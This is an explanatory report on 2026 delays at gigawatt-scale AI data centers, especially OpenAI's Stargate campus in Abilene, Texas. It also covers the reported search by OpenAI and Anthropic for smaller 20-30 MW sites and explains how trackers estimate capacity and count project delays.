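# Delays at gigawatt AI data centers and the search by OpenAI and Anthropic for 20-30 MW sites (2026)

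## What was reported in September 2026 and what the terms mean

In September 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, were looking for data centers with a power supply of 20 to 30 megawatts (MW). Over the previous year, they had signed for sites 15 to 400 times as large. Many of those sites were still under construction, and some were running late. Within days, press reports said the companies wanted small sites because the large ones were behind schedule. That may well be right, but it is an inference, and CNBC's sources had made a narrower claim.

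### The talks

On September 18, CNBC reported that Anthropic had explored deals of 20-30 MW in the United Kingdom and the Nordic countries. Four people told CNBC this, and two of them said OpenAI was also looking in the Nordics, according to 李 in *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心*, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Another person said both companies had discussed deals of that size in the United States, according to Santos (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI pursue smaller AI data center deals*. All of these people asked for anonymity because the negotiations were private. The evidence is fairly good for Anthropic in Europe but weak for the United States, where it comes from only one person.

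OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the talks. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was building a "diversified compute portfolio" ("compute" means computing capacity) and that different kinds of work need different infrastructure. The spokesperson said OpenAI judges possible partners on its requirements and on performance, reliability, timing and cost. ServerNews' *Anthropic и OpenAI переключились на аренду небольших ИИ ЦОД* (2026) gives a longer version of the reply, in which OpenAI also said it was talking to a wide range of partners. Anthropic declined to comment.

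Most coverage repeated an explanation from outside both companies. Jabez Tan, head of research at the analyst firm Structure Research, told CNBC that small deals appeal because they provide usable capacity sooner. A few megawatts at a site that already has power can be more practical than a long wait for a much larger block in one place. Tan said several small sites add up when the work can be split between them. This is a plausible reason for anyone to want such a deal, but it is weaker evidence of why OpenAI and Anthropic wanted one than a statement from someone directly involved.

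CNBC's sources described talks, with no signed lease and no site in use. In August, Fossen (2026), in *Anthropic er trolig kunden i Tydal*, had already named Anthropic as the probable but unconfirmed customer of a data center in Tydal, Norway. OpenAI had paused its British project in April, citing regulation and energy prices, and a week later it was also said to have decided not to rent directly from the data center company Nscale in Norway, as McCallion reported in *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. Five months after that, it was looking in the Nordics again. OpenAI probably would not have behaved this way if it were willing to take any capacity it could get, which is a reason to take the word "cost" in the spokesperson's reply seriously.

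Both companies were seeking the small sites in addition to large ones. OpenAI said that in April it had passed the original 10-gigawatt (GW) target for Stargate, its data center program, and it has since committed to 3 GW more in Georgia and 8 GW in Ohio. Anthropic had signed in August for about 460 MW from Nscale in West Virginia, and DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* described later negotiations over another contract of the same value.

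### Where the link to late campuses came from

On September 17, the day before CNBC's report, the Wall Street Journal wrote about Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's best-known data center, in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe was now also making small data centers in a factory. According to the summary in ServerNews' *Crusoe, застройщик ЦОД OpenAI Stargate, привлекла $3,9 млрд* (2026), these would be quicker and cheaper than large construction projects, which were growing more expensive and running late across the country. The Journal article was about Crusoe's business, not the talks that CNBC's sources described.

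On September 22, the computing news site Tom's Hardware linked the search to the delays. In the headline of *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, Uko (2026) wrote that the companies were scrambling for small sites "as massive gigawatt projects lag". The "as" could mean "because" or only "while". Uko's subheading, "Demand is the immediate concern", gives a different explanation from lateness. Even a campus built on schedule takes years, so a company whose customers want more than its chips can deliver would want 25 MW next spring whether or not its big projects were late.

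There is decent evidence that Anthropic was in that position. It rented two supercomputers, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, from the rocket company SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that shortly after signing, Anthropic raised the limits on how much customers could use its models. It had apparently set those limits because it didn't have enough computers.

Another explanation is that 20 or 30 MW may simply be what is available in Britain. CNBC noted that much of Europe is short of land and power for data centers, and that large projects in the United States and elsewhere face growing resistance from local residents.

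### Megawatts and gigawatts

People in the industry measure a data center's size by its power rather than its floor area or number of computers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* ranks power as the most important thing to know about a data center, because it determines where companies can build. Power also limits how many chips a site can run.

A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is 1,000 MW. Both measure the rate at which a site draws electricity. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bloomberg* (2026) equated the 460 MW of Anthropic's West Virginia deal with the electricity use of 345,000 American households, or 750 households per megawatt. The table applies that ratio to the other sites. A campus is a set of data center buildings on one site that share a power supply. The figure for Abilene is the campus's full planned capacity, as Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller,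 described it in TechSpot's *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck* (2026).

| Site | Power | Equivalent in US households | Equivalent in 25 MW sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small site | 25 MW | 19,000 | 1 |
| Anthropic's deal in West Virginia | 460 MW | 345,000 | 18 |
| Abilene campus, as planned | 2.1 GW | 1.6 million | 84 |
| OpenAI's Georgia commitment | 3 GW | 2.3 million | 120 |
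| OpenAI's Ohio commitment | 8 GW | 6 million | 320 |

All of the large figures are plans or contracts. How much of that power reaches working chips, and when, is a separate matter.

A site's power can also be measured in two ways. Facility power is everything the site draws, including power for cooling and losses in its electrical equipment. IT power is the computers' share. The usual ratio is about 1.3 to 1, so a site that draws 26 MW from the grid has about 20 MW for its computers. Companies and analysts quote both figures, often without saying which they mean. Epoch AI, writing about the finance behind Anthropic's data centers, counts 1.43 GW of IT capacity, which would mean nearly 1.9 GW at the grid connection. CNBC didn't specify which measure its range used. If it refers to facility power, each site would have some 15 to 23 MW for computers; if it refers to IT power, each would need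 26 to 39 MW from the grid. The difference is too small to change the overall story, but it matters when calculating how many small sites would replace a large campus.

### Training and inference

AI companies use their chips mainly for training and inference. Training creates a model by processing an enormous amount of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, such as a question to a chatbot or a task for a coding agent.

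Training a leading model is a single huge calculation. Epoch AI estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need several hundred thousand years to train xAI's Grok 4 model. To finish in a useful time, developers split the work among many chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands. The main technical argument for a giant campus is that these chips must keep exchanging results, so developers pack them close together on very fast networks.

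Inference is easier to divide among sites because each user's request is independent of the others. A company can put copies of a model at several sites and send each request to one with spare capacity. Lochmiller told the Wall Street Journal that "you don't actually need an Abilene" for inference, and that running it at that scale "can be a bit of overkill". Lochmiller sells small data centers, but Tan, who does not, made much the same point to CNBC.

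If the companies did want sites of 20-30 MW, they probably wanted them for inference. Bisnow, a property news service, argues that inference generally needs to be near large populations and good network connections, so a growing share of AI computing will move to smaller buildings close to cities. The property firm JLL expects inference to use more of the world's data center capacity than training from 2027. On this view, the companies would have looked for small sites even if every campus had opened on time. The argument fits Britain better than the Nordics, which are far from most of Europe's users and whose obvious attraction is cheaper electricity.

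### Who builds, who rents and who uses

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computers, and several companies are usually involved in providing them. A landowner sells or leases the site. A developer secures the permits and power and puts up the buildings. A cloud company leases the buildings, fills them with chips and rents the computing capacity to the AI company, which uses it to run its models. At Abilene, Crusoe developed eight buildings for the cloud company Oracle, which rents the computing capacity to OpenAI.

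The roles can overlap. Crusoe is a developer that also rents out its own chips, so it is also a neocloud, the industry's term for a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nscale and CoreWeave are also neoclouds.

OpenAI originally planned to own its data centers. Lenders would not finance construction on that scale for a company that had yet to make a profit, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*. OpenAI therefore turned to companies that could borrow. Some of Anthropic's sites also need a guarantor. Institutional investors have lent about $15.2 billion toward the 1.43 GW that Epoch AI counted, and Google has promised conditional support if Fluidstack, the neocloud that rents the buildings, stops paying.

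Anthropic has since begun to rent data centers without going through a cloud company. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, it warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, its main cloud suppliers, are also its competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs". Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company began signing leases under a program called Anthropic Direct around September 30, 2026. Anthropic rents directly from partners, who still find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years.

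A delay at the building site passes down this chain to a company with no control over the work. In 2025 this happened at a data center of about 260 MW in Denton, Texas, which CoreWeave planned to rent to OpenAI. Heavy summer rain and strong winds kept contractors from pouring concrete and delayed the work by about 60 days, and design changes delayed it further, according to earlier Wall Street Journal reporting recounted in *如出一辙！又一则“数据中心停工”消息引爆美国AI股新一轮调整？* (龙, 2026). Completion slipped by several months. OpenAI was waiting for CoreWeave, which was itself waiting for the building. When investors asked about the delay, CoreWeave's finance chief attributed it to a data center supplier.

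### Does lateness explain the search?

The Information, a technology news site, had reported that the first 1.2 GW of the Abilene campus should be running by mid-2026. Crusoe finished the first two buildings very quickly. It had planned to complete the third and fourth in March 2026, but they were still not online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026).

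Delays may not fully explain the search for small sites. In the same analysis, Cleanview found that delays at Abilene let Anthropic and its partners build a gigawatt-scale data center before OpenAI did. If delays were the whole reason, we would expect OpenAI to be searching harder, yet four of CNBC's sources said Anthropic was looking for small sites and only two said OpenAI was. This is weak evidence, because the number of people who talk to a reporter is a poor measure of how hard a company is looking.

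Settling this requires knowing which large projects were late, by how many months, and why. The causes matter because a small site that already has power does not have to wait for a new gas plant, a new transmission line or a county board vote, though it still needs transformers and electricians, as large sites do. If the large campuses were waiting mainly for power or approvals, then going small was a sensible response to the delays. If they were waiting for equipment and workers, the search for small sites makes more sense as a response to demand or to the needs of inference, and the companies might have begun it even without the delays.

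## How a gigawatt campus is built and how its delay is measured

A gigawatt campus opens in stages. The developer finishes one building at a time, the tenant fills each one with chips, and the last building may start operating years after the first. A company can truthfully announce that a campus is running while most of it is still under construction, and a newspaper can call the same campus late. To judge both claims, it helps to know the order of the work and which date someone actually promised.

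### The order of the work

A developer first secures land and gets the local government's permission to put a data center on it. At the same time, it arranges power, either by contracting with the utility for a grid connection or by planning to generate electricity on site. It also needs building permits and usually an air-quality permit, because even data centers on grid power keep diesel generators for emergencies.

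The work before construction can take longer than construction itself, and satellite images show almost none of it. Getting from buying land to delivering a data center can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), who write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells forecasts of data center construction. In their view, a project generally stops being speculative when it has at least two of three things: land, a definite source of power, and approved permits.

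Contractors then work in parallel. Some clear the land, pour the foundations and put up the shell (the frame, walls and roof), while others build a substation, a power plant, or both. The substation lowers high-voltage electricity to a level the site can use. According to Cleanview's reading of satellite images, work on the gas turbines at Abilene lasted from December 2024 to January 2026, while the data center buildings were going up beside them. Experienced developers order transformers and other equipment with long delivery times before the shell goes up.

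Fit-out begins once the shell is built. Crews install chillers, pipes, switchgear and cables, and the developer then hands the building over to its tenant. The chips are not yet running at handover, so the date is easy to misread. The tenant still has to install the racks (the cabinets that hold the chips), connect them to the network and test them. First power is when a building begins to draw electricity for its computers. At full load, all of its chips can run at once.

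In practice the stages overlap. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that land clearing for the first building began around the end of May 2024. By late June 2025 the chillers were in place and Oracle had begun delivering racks, although interior work was not due to finish until September. The building was fully running around September 26, 2025, sixteen months after clearing began. It had 103 MW of IT power, an eighth of the campus's planned total.

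### The slowest stage sets the opening date

Take a hypothetical developer that starts on the building and the power supply on the same day. The shell takes 12 months and fit-out another 5. The power supply takes 30 months. Once both are ready, the tenant needs 2 months to bring the chips up to full load. The opening month is whichever track finishes later, plus those 2 months:

opening month = max(12 + 5, 30) + 2 = 32

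The building is ready in month 17 but doesn't get electricity for another 13 months. The table shows what happens if the developer speeds up either track.

| Hypothetical case | Building ready | Power ready | Full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Month 17 | Month 30 | Month 32 |
| Shell takes 8 months, not 12 | Month 13 | Month 30 | Month 32 |
| Power takes 24 months, not 30 | Month 17 | Month 24 | Month 26 |
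| Site already has power | Month 17 | Month 0 | Month 19 |

Building the shell faster doesn't bring the opening forward in this case, and it may cost money because the developer pays interest on an empty building for longer. Each month saved on the power supply brings the opening forward by a month, until the supply takes less than 17 months and the building's construction time determines the opening date.

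The same thing can happen inside one building. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey data center for the neocloud Nebius in four months, using prefabricated parts. The shell went up very quickly, Knuhtsen and colleagues found from satellite images, but the mechanical and electrical work took far longer and determined when the project finished. They estimate that the 50 MW were complete in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months, which is still fast for the industry.

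The rule is less strict for a large campus built in phases. The first building at Abilene needed only about 150 MW. A developer can often find that much power long before the full gigawatt is available, so a campus can start early even if it is finished late.

### How outsiders follow the work

The research group Epoch AI keeps a free database of large AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three main kinds of evidence: satellite images, permits and company statements. In the images, the most useful thing to look for is cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the amount of cooling outside a building indicates how much computing it can hold. Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and calculate:

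IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. They multiply IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others, to get facility power. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit.

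The method is often less precise than that. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 1,000 MW could well have 750 or 1,350 MW. It once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the method can't measure them.

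Images are also poor evidence of whether a finished building is running. By default, Epoch AI assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, and it postpones the date if cooling or power equipment has not appeared by then. At Abilene it also considered how many cars were parked outside. In April 2026 it wrongly counted four Abilene buildings as running, partly because the third and fourth looked complete from above. Days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which meant only the first two buildings were running, and Epoch AI halved its estimate.

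Permits list a building's planned size and date, but developers often change their plans after filing. Companies know the most about their own sites, but one calls a site "operational" when it draws power and another when the chips are working. Companies also tend to be optimistic. In September 2025 an executive at the New Jersey project said the building was about to be delivered, but a satellite image from mid-December showed that the second half of its chillers was still not in place.

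### How long a gigawatt takes

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) put the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power at 1 to 3.6 years. Some of these times were forecasts, including the low end, which was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, one of the supercomputers Anthropic later rented.

Epoch AI also forecast when five campuses would pass 1 GW in 2026, and several seem to have taken longer. It expected the campus Amazon was building for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to pass 1 GW in January. Cleanview put the date at March, though two months is a small gap between trackers with different methods. Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass 1 GW in July. That required seven buildings at its figure of 147 MW each, and Epoch AI now estimates that the seventh and eighth began running around November 1. That would be two years and five months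 after land clearing and more than three months later than forecast. Epoch AI extrapolated the November date from the pace of an earlier building because Oracle gave no date for the last two.

The other forecasts were for Colossus 2 in February, a Microsoft site in Fayetteville in March and Meta's Prometheus in May. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Colossus 2 at about 946 MW of IT power in November, comfortably over 1 GW of facility power. The Microsoft and Meta sites ranked below Abilene, which had 824 MW of IT power, so at the usual 1.2 ratio of facility to IT power they were probably still under 1 GW. The forecasts were months too optimistic, but the range of 1 to 3.6 years still looks reasonable.

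Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, describes the largest sites as going from empty land to operation in under two years. This newer, shorter figure doesn't replace the range for a full gigawatt, because a site can be in operation with one building. Build times look longer when measured from an earlier date, such as the announcement. Meta announced a data center in Temple, Texas, in 2022, stopped to redesign it for AI and opened it in 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Buildout Faces the Execution Test*.

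### What OpenAI had scheduled

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) set out a schedule for the program's seven US sites. The table gives the version of April 23, 2026, after the correction at Abilene. Capacities are facility power.

| Site | Planned capacity | Construction began | Projected completion | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q2 2024 | Q4 2026 | On-site gas and grid |
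| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | On-site, type unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Q4 2025 | Unknown | Grid |

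Abilene is listed at 1.2 GW rather than 2.1 GW because OpenAI chose not to use a planned expansion there, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW. In April, Abilene was the only site with any capacity running, about 0.3 GW. Five of the other six sites had the same projected completion date, so those dates are probably rough estimates.

The April schedule is a useful baseline, but it already included some delay. In December 2025, Oracle moved the delivery of several OpenAI data centers from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*. A site that opens on the April schedule could still be a year later than OpenAI first expected.

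Two larger projects came afterward. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a campus in Effingham County, Georgia, which it is designing and developing itself rather than through a partner. Data Center Frontier's *Land and Expand* reported that OpenAI has contracted with the utility Georgia Power for 3.2 GW, in phases from 2028 through 2032. OpenAI has committed to 8 GW at the other project, in southern Ohio, which is separate from the small Lordstown site. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* gave 10 GW for the Ohio project when OpenAI still hoped to break ground. The smaller number may count only IT power, which would fit the usual ratio of IT power to total power, or the plan may have changed. As of September 2026, it was too early for either project to be late.

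### Late, or not due yet

A campus is late if it has missed a published date, or if its latest expected date is later than an earlier one. The slip is the difference between the two dates. An unfinished campus with a 2028 deadline isn't necessarily late, but press coverage often doesn't distinguish clearly between unfinished and late campuses.

At the Shackelford County campus, for example, the developer, Vantage, had said it would hand over the first of ten buildings in the second half of 2026. Epoch AI expected the whole campus to be finished at the end of 2028. In April 2026, however, Tom's Hardware gave Vantage's date as the delivery date for the entire project, which has a planned IT power of 1.4 GW. It contrasted that date with satellite images of six cleared plots and signs of building on only one, which made the campus look far behind schedule. The satellite analytics firm SynMax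 thought one building might be ready by the end of 2026 but that 2027 was more realistic. If so, the first building would be some months late, a much shorter delay than the Tom's Hardware report implied. The companies involved in the projects denied that they were behind.

Forecasts for the New Mexico campus differed. In June 2026 Epoch AI found no completed roofs and judged this consistent with completion in 2028. That same month, Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for first power to 2029 because the site lacked a gas pipeline. Oracle was telling investors that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. I would give the most weight to the 2029 forecast because it rests on regulatory filings about the pipeline, whose status can't be determined from satellite images of the campus.

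Milam County's first building was due by October 2026, according to regulatory filings. So when CNBC reported the talks in September, Abilene was the only one of the seven sites that had clearly missed a published date, though OpenAI had good reason to expect more delays.

### Counting delays across the industry

Industry-wide counts vary widely, mainly because they are based on different lists of projects. The research firm Sightline Climate used developers' announcements and found 140 large projects worldwide, totaling at least 16 GW, due to open in 2026. Only 5 GW was under construction, and a large data center typically needs more than a year after permitting to get power. Sightline therefore predicted that 30% to 50% of the projects would be late, Latitude Media reported. In 2025, 26% of 110 projects were late.

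Other outlets turned the prediction into a claim that half of the US capacity due in 2026 would be delayed or canceled, which went well beyond the evidence. In February, Sightline's own database had only nine canceled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that many of the projects on the list had no customer, equipment or realistic chance of opening in 2026, and that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, their own forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by about 1% for the data centers that big cloud companies build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for rented ones. Their criticism of the list is convincing, but their own numbers are harder to assess because SemiAnalysis sells its model and, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking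 Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes, does not make it public.

In April 2026 the Financial Times used satellite images to report that almost 40% of US data center projects were at risk of falling behind, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. SynMax had measured developers' progress in clearing land and laying foundations, and the newspaper checked this against public statements and permits. According to Network World's *Almost 40% of data center projects will be late this year* (2026), the newspaper counted a project as late if it would miss its date by at least three months.

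SynMax's later *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* estimates that the US capacity opening in 2026 will be a quarter to a third below the common forecast. It also finds that projects already under construction were on schedule and that most delay came before land clearing. This suggests that power and permits delay the industry as a whole more than a shortage of builders does. The finding explains less about Stargate, where developers had started work at all seven sites and still had problems.

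Other counts cover projects that met opposition. Fortune (2026) reported that the research firm Data Center Watch found at least 75 US projects, worth more than $130 billion, delayed or canceled in the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter, the firm counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that local opposition had blocked or delayed, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reported that cancellations doubled in the third quarter and an estimated $64 billion of planned investment stopped. Adding these figures together would not measure delay, because they combine canceled projects with projects that may have lost only three months to a hearing.

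The same problem affects the best-known number from the autumn. On October 18, 2026, the Financial Times reported that at least 47 large US data center projects had run into trouble that year. The count came from RegLayer, a firm that tracks regulation. 정승필 (2026) wrote for the Korean news site iNews24 that the 47 include projects that were delayed, were withdrawn by their developers or failed to win approval. Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, wrote that all 47 had "already fallen through", which can't be right if some were only delayed. Neither account gives the number of delayed projects, which could be a handful or a majority of the 47.

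It is also hard to say whether 47 is a lot. MEED reported that the data company GlobalData counted 583 projects announced in 2025 alone, and that construction had yet to begin on 526 of them. GlobalData's list is probably broader than RegLayer's, so dividing 47 by 583 would not give a failure rate. Many of the 526 are not late, because they were never supposed to be under construction by now.

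## Abilene, Texas: a fast start and late later buildings

Abilene is the only Stargate campus with enough history to compare with its schedule. Crusoe got the first building running about a year after steel started going up, which is very fast. It had promised the last six buildings on a similar timetable, but they took longer.

### The first two buildings

Crusoe started work on the site in June 2024 and began vertical construction (the frame and walls) that September. Crusoe (2025) announced on March 18 that it expected to energize the first two buildings in the first half of the year. It seems to have done so, since Oracle's racks were arriving by late June. On September 30, Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was "up and running" and doing some training and inference. Cleanview counts 12 months from the start of vertical construction to operation for both buildings, faster than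 any other project it has measured.

The 12 months probably applies to only one of the first two buildings. Oracle (2025) listed one building as running and seven as under construction in a fact sheet from about a week before Crusoe's announcement. Epoch AI saw trucks and construction equipment beside the second building in a satellite image from September 26, and estimates that it was fully running around December 24. Lockwood found consistent dates in filings for one of the early buildings, with September 2025 for the shell and December for the fit-out. So the first building took about 12 months from the start of vertical construction and the second about 15. Both are fast, but the 15 months was a better guide to the rest of the campus.

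### The winter outage

In January 2026, winter weather damaged Abilene's liquid cooling equipment and took the data centers offline for a few days, according to the energy newsletter Powerstack. Liquid circulating in a closed loop of pipes cools the chips, which can't run for long if the flow stops.

Accounts of the outage differ. Cleanview, citing The Information, wrote that problems with power and cooling equipment took the campus offline "for days at a time" during the winter, which suggests more than one outage. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* describes a single outage that took down "several buildings", although only two were running. An OpenAI engineer told The Information that Crusoe's "fail and iterate" strategy "has definitely not been cheap".

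Losing both buildings for three days would reduce a year's computing by less than 1%. The outage may have done more damage to the business relationship between OpenAI and Crusoe. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* mentions it as a source of friction between the two companies.

### The expansion OpenAI turned down

On March 6, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to rent another 600 MW next to the eight buildings. They had been discussing it since mid-2025 but had never signed a lease. According to Bloomberg, the financing negotiations had dragged on and OpenAI kept changing its forecasts of its computing needs. Three days later, Gardizy (2026) offered another explanation in *The Real Reason OpenAI Walked Away From an Oracle Stargate Expansion*. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the article, power for the expansion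 was about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling a newer generation of chips, Vera Rubin.

Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). It said that it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep" and that it had finished leasing the sites for a separate 4.5 GW agreement with OpenAI. Neither of these claims contradicted the report that the expansion was off. Bloomberg's Ed Ludlow then repeated that the expansion lease was not going ahead, but agreed that the 4.5 GW agreement was on track. Sachin Katti, who is in charge of expanding OpenAI's computing capacity, more or less confirmed this. He wrote of the Abilene site that OpenAI had "considered expanding it further" but had decided to put the capacity elsewhere, Industrial Info reported.

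Other companies wanted the space. Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold it and approached Meta about renting it, reportedly to keep out chips from its competitor AMD, but Microsoft took it. Crusoe (2026) announced on March 27 that it would build Microsoft a separate 900 MW campus on the adjacent land, with two buildings and an on-site power plant. It expected to energize the first building in mid-2027. The two buildings will have a total of 672 MW of IT power, so Microsoft's campus may not be much larger than the expansion OpenAI turned down.

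Microsoft's schedule supports The Information's claim about power, since its first building won't have electricity until about 15 months after OpenAI's decision became public. The outage is a weaker explanation. By March, Industrial Info, which tracks construction projects, had listed two Abilene buildings as canceled for several months. If those were the expansion buildings, the plan was already in trouble before the January weather.

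The argument about newer chips is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that Microsoft's site will have the computing power of 1.48 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, compared with 1.02 million at the original campus. Dividing each figure by the site's IT power gives:

Microsoft's site: 1,481,000 ÷ 672 MW = about 2,200 H100-equivalents per MW

Original campus: 1,019,000 ÷ 824 MW = about 1,240 H100-equivalents per MW

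Microsoft should get about 1.8 times as much computing from each megawatt. That is a good reason not to fill a 2027 building with 2025 chips, but not obviously a reason to give up the building. Crusoe designed Microsoft's buildings for the next generation of chips, and OpenAI could presumably have asked for the same. The difference between the two tenants may have been money. Oracle, which would have paid for OpenAI's expansion, reportedly had more than $100 billion in debt from its Stargate commitments and was spending more cash than it brought in.

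OpenAI's decision did not delay the original eight buildings. It is some evidence that OpenAI dislikes waiting for power, since it gave up several hundred megawatts that were at least a year away. But Katti said the capacity would go to other locations, and OpenAI was developing several other large campuses at the time, so the decision is not good evidence that the search for small sites began here.

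### Were the third and fourth buildings late?

The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) for the third building, part of the state's review of disabled access, lists a start date of March 21, 2025, and a completion date exactly a year later. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists the same dates for the fourth. On June 9, Crusoe (2026) described the first two buildings as operational and the other six as under construction. If that was accurate, the slip was at least:

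March 21 to June 9, 2026 = 80 days, or a little over two and a half months

Cleanview based its claim that the buildings were late on these same dates, which are not quite comparable. The filings list a cost of $292 million for each building. For later buildings at Abilene, the developer filed separately for a $292 million shell and a $384 million fit-out, so the March date for the third and fourth buildings probably refers only to their shells. Crusoe may have finished those shells on time, since both buildings looked complete in a satellite image from March 24.

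The dates in the filings are only approximate. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation filings list a completion date of December 21, 2026, for the sixth building's shell, but May 26, about seven months earlier, for its fit-out. Crews can start interior work before the shell is complete, but they can't finish it until the shell is done. The developer probably entered estimates to get the paperwork reviewed.

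Oracle's sales figures help to narrow down when the third and fourth buildings opened. Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, told investors on September 10 that Oracle had delivered 131,000 chips at Abilene in its latest quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Those quarters ran from March through May and from June through August. Each building holds about 50,000 chips, so the deliveries work out as follows:

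March to May: 131,000 ÷ 1.9 = about 69,000 chips, or 1.4 buildings

June to August: 131,000 chips, or 2.6 buildings

The total is 200,000 chips, enough for four buildings. Magouyrk said that the customer now had six of the eight buildings. If Oracle was no longer adding chips to the first two buildings in the spring, the third had probably received its chips by the end of May, and the fourth was probably only partly filled. In that case, Crusoe's June statement was slightly out of date for the third building but correct for the fourth, which opened at least two and a half months after the date in the filing.

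### Why two trackers gave such different numbers

On April 17, Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had 0.6 GW running. Cleanview's account implies a third of that, 0.2 GW, a few weeks earlier. It says Amazon's Indiana campus passed 1 GW in March and had five times as much capacity as Stargate.

Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from Epoch AI mistakenly counting four running buildings, while Cleanview counted two. After Oracle's April 22 post, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) moved the date for reaching 600 MW from April 1 to late May. Epoch AI had noticed fewer parked cars beside the third and fourth buildings than beside the first two. In hindsight, that was a better clue to whether they were running than the buildings' finished exteriors.

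The rest of the gap comes from the two kinds of megawatt. Two buildings have 206 MW of IT power but draw nearly 300 MW in total, and Epoch AI was using the larger measure. Crusoe adds to the confusion by using both. It describes the first phase as "two 100 MW buildings" and the campus as 1.2 GW, although eight buildings of 100 MW would make only 0.8 GW. The whole disagreement is:

4 buildings × 147 MW of facility power = 588 MW

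2 buildings × 103 MW of IT power = 206 MW

Cleanview was right about how many buildings were running, but its comparison with Amazon's Indiana campus may overstate Amazon's lead. If Cleanview's 1 GW figure for that campus was facility power, Amazon's lead on the same measure was still large, but about 3.4 to 1 rather than 5 to 1.

One corrected copy of Epoch AI's report can still mislead readers, because Epoch AI changed the current capacity to 0.3 GW but left in a sentence saying that four of the eight buildings were operating.

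### The campus in late 2026

Magouyrk said in September that Abilene "continues to deliver at an extraordinary pace" and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model was trained there. The six buildings Oracle had delivered have 618 MW of IT power, three quarters of the site's total. That is about 0.9 GW of facility power, so Abilene was still short of a gigawatt when CNBC reported the search for small sites.

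The status of the last two buildings is less certain. Epoch AI now lists all eight as operational, but its estimated start date of November 1 for the seventh and eighth seems slightly early. In March, the eighth building looked about as far along as the third had the previous September, so Epoch assumed it would also need seven more months. Epoch has since moved the third building's start from April to May 23, almost eight months after the September image. By the same reasoning, the eighth would have started in mid-November. The last two buildings may well have been running by early December, but 618 MW is the last figure Oracle has confirmed.

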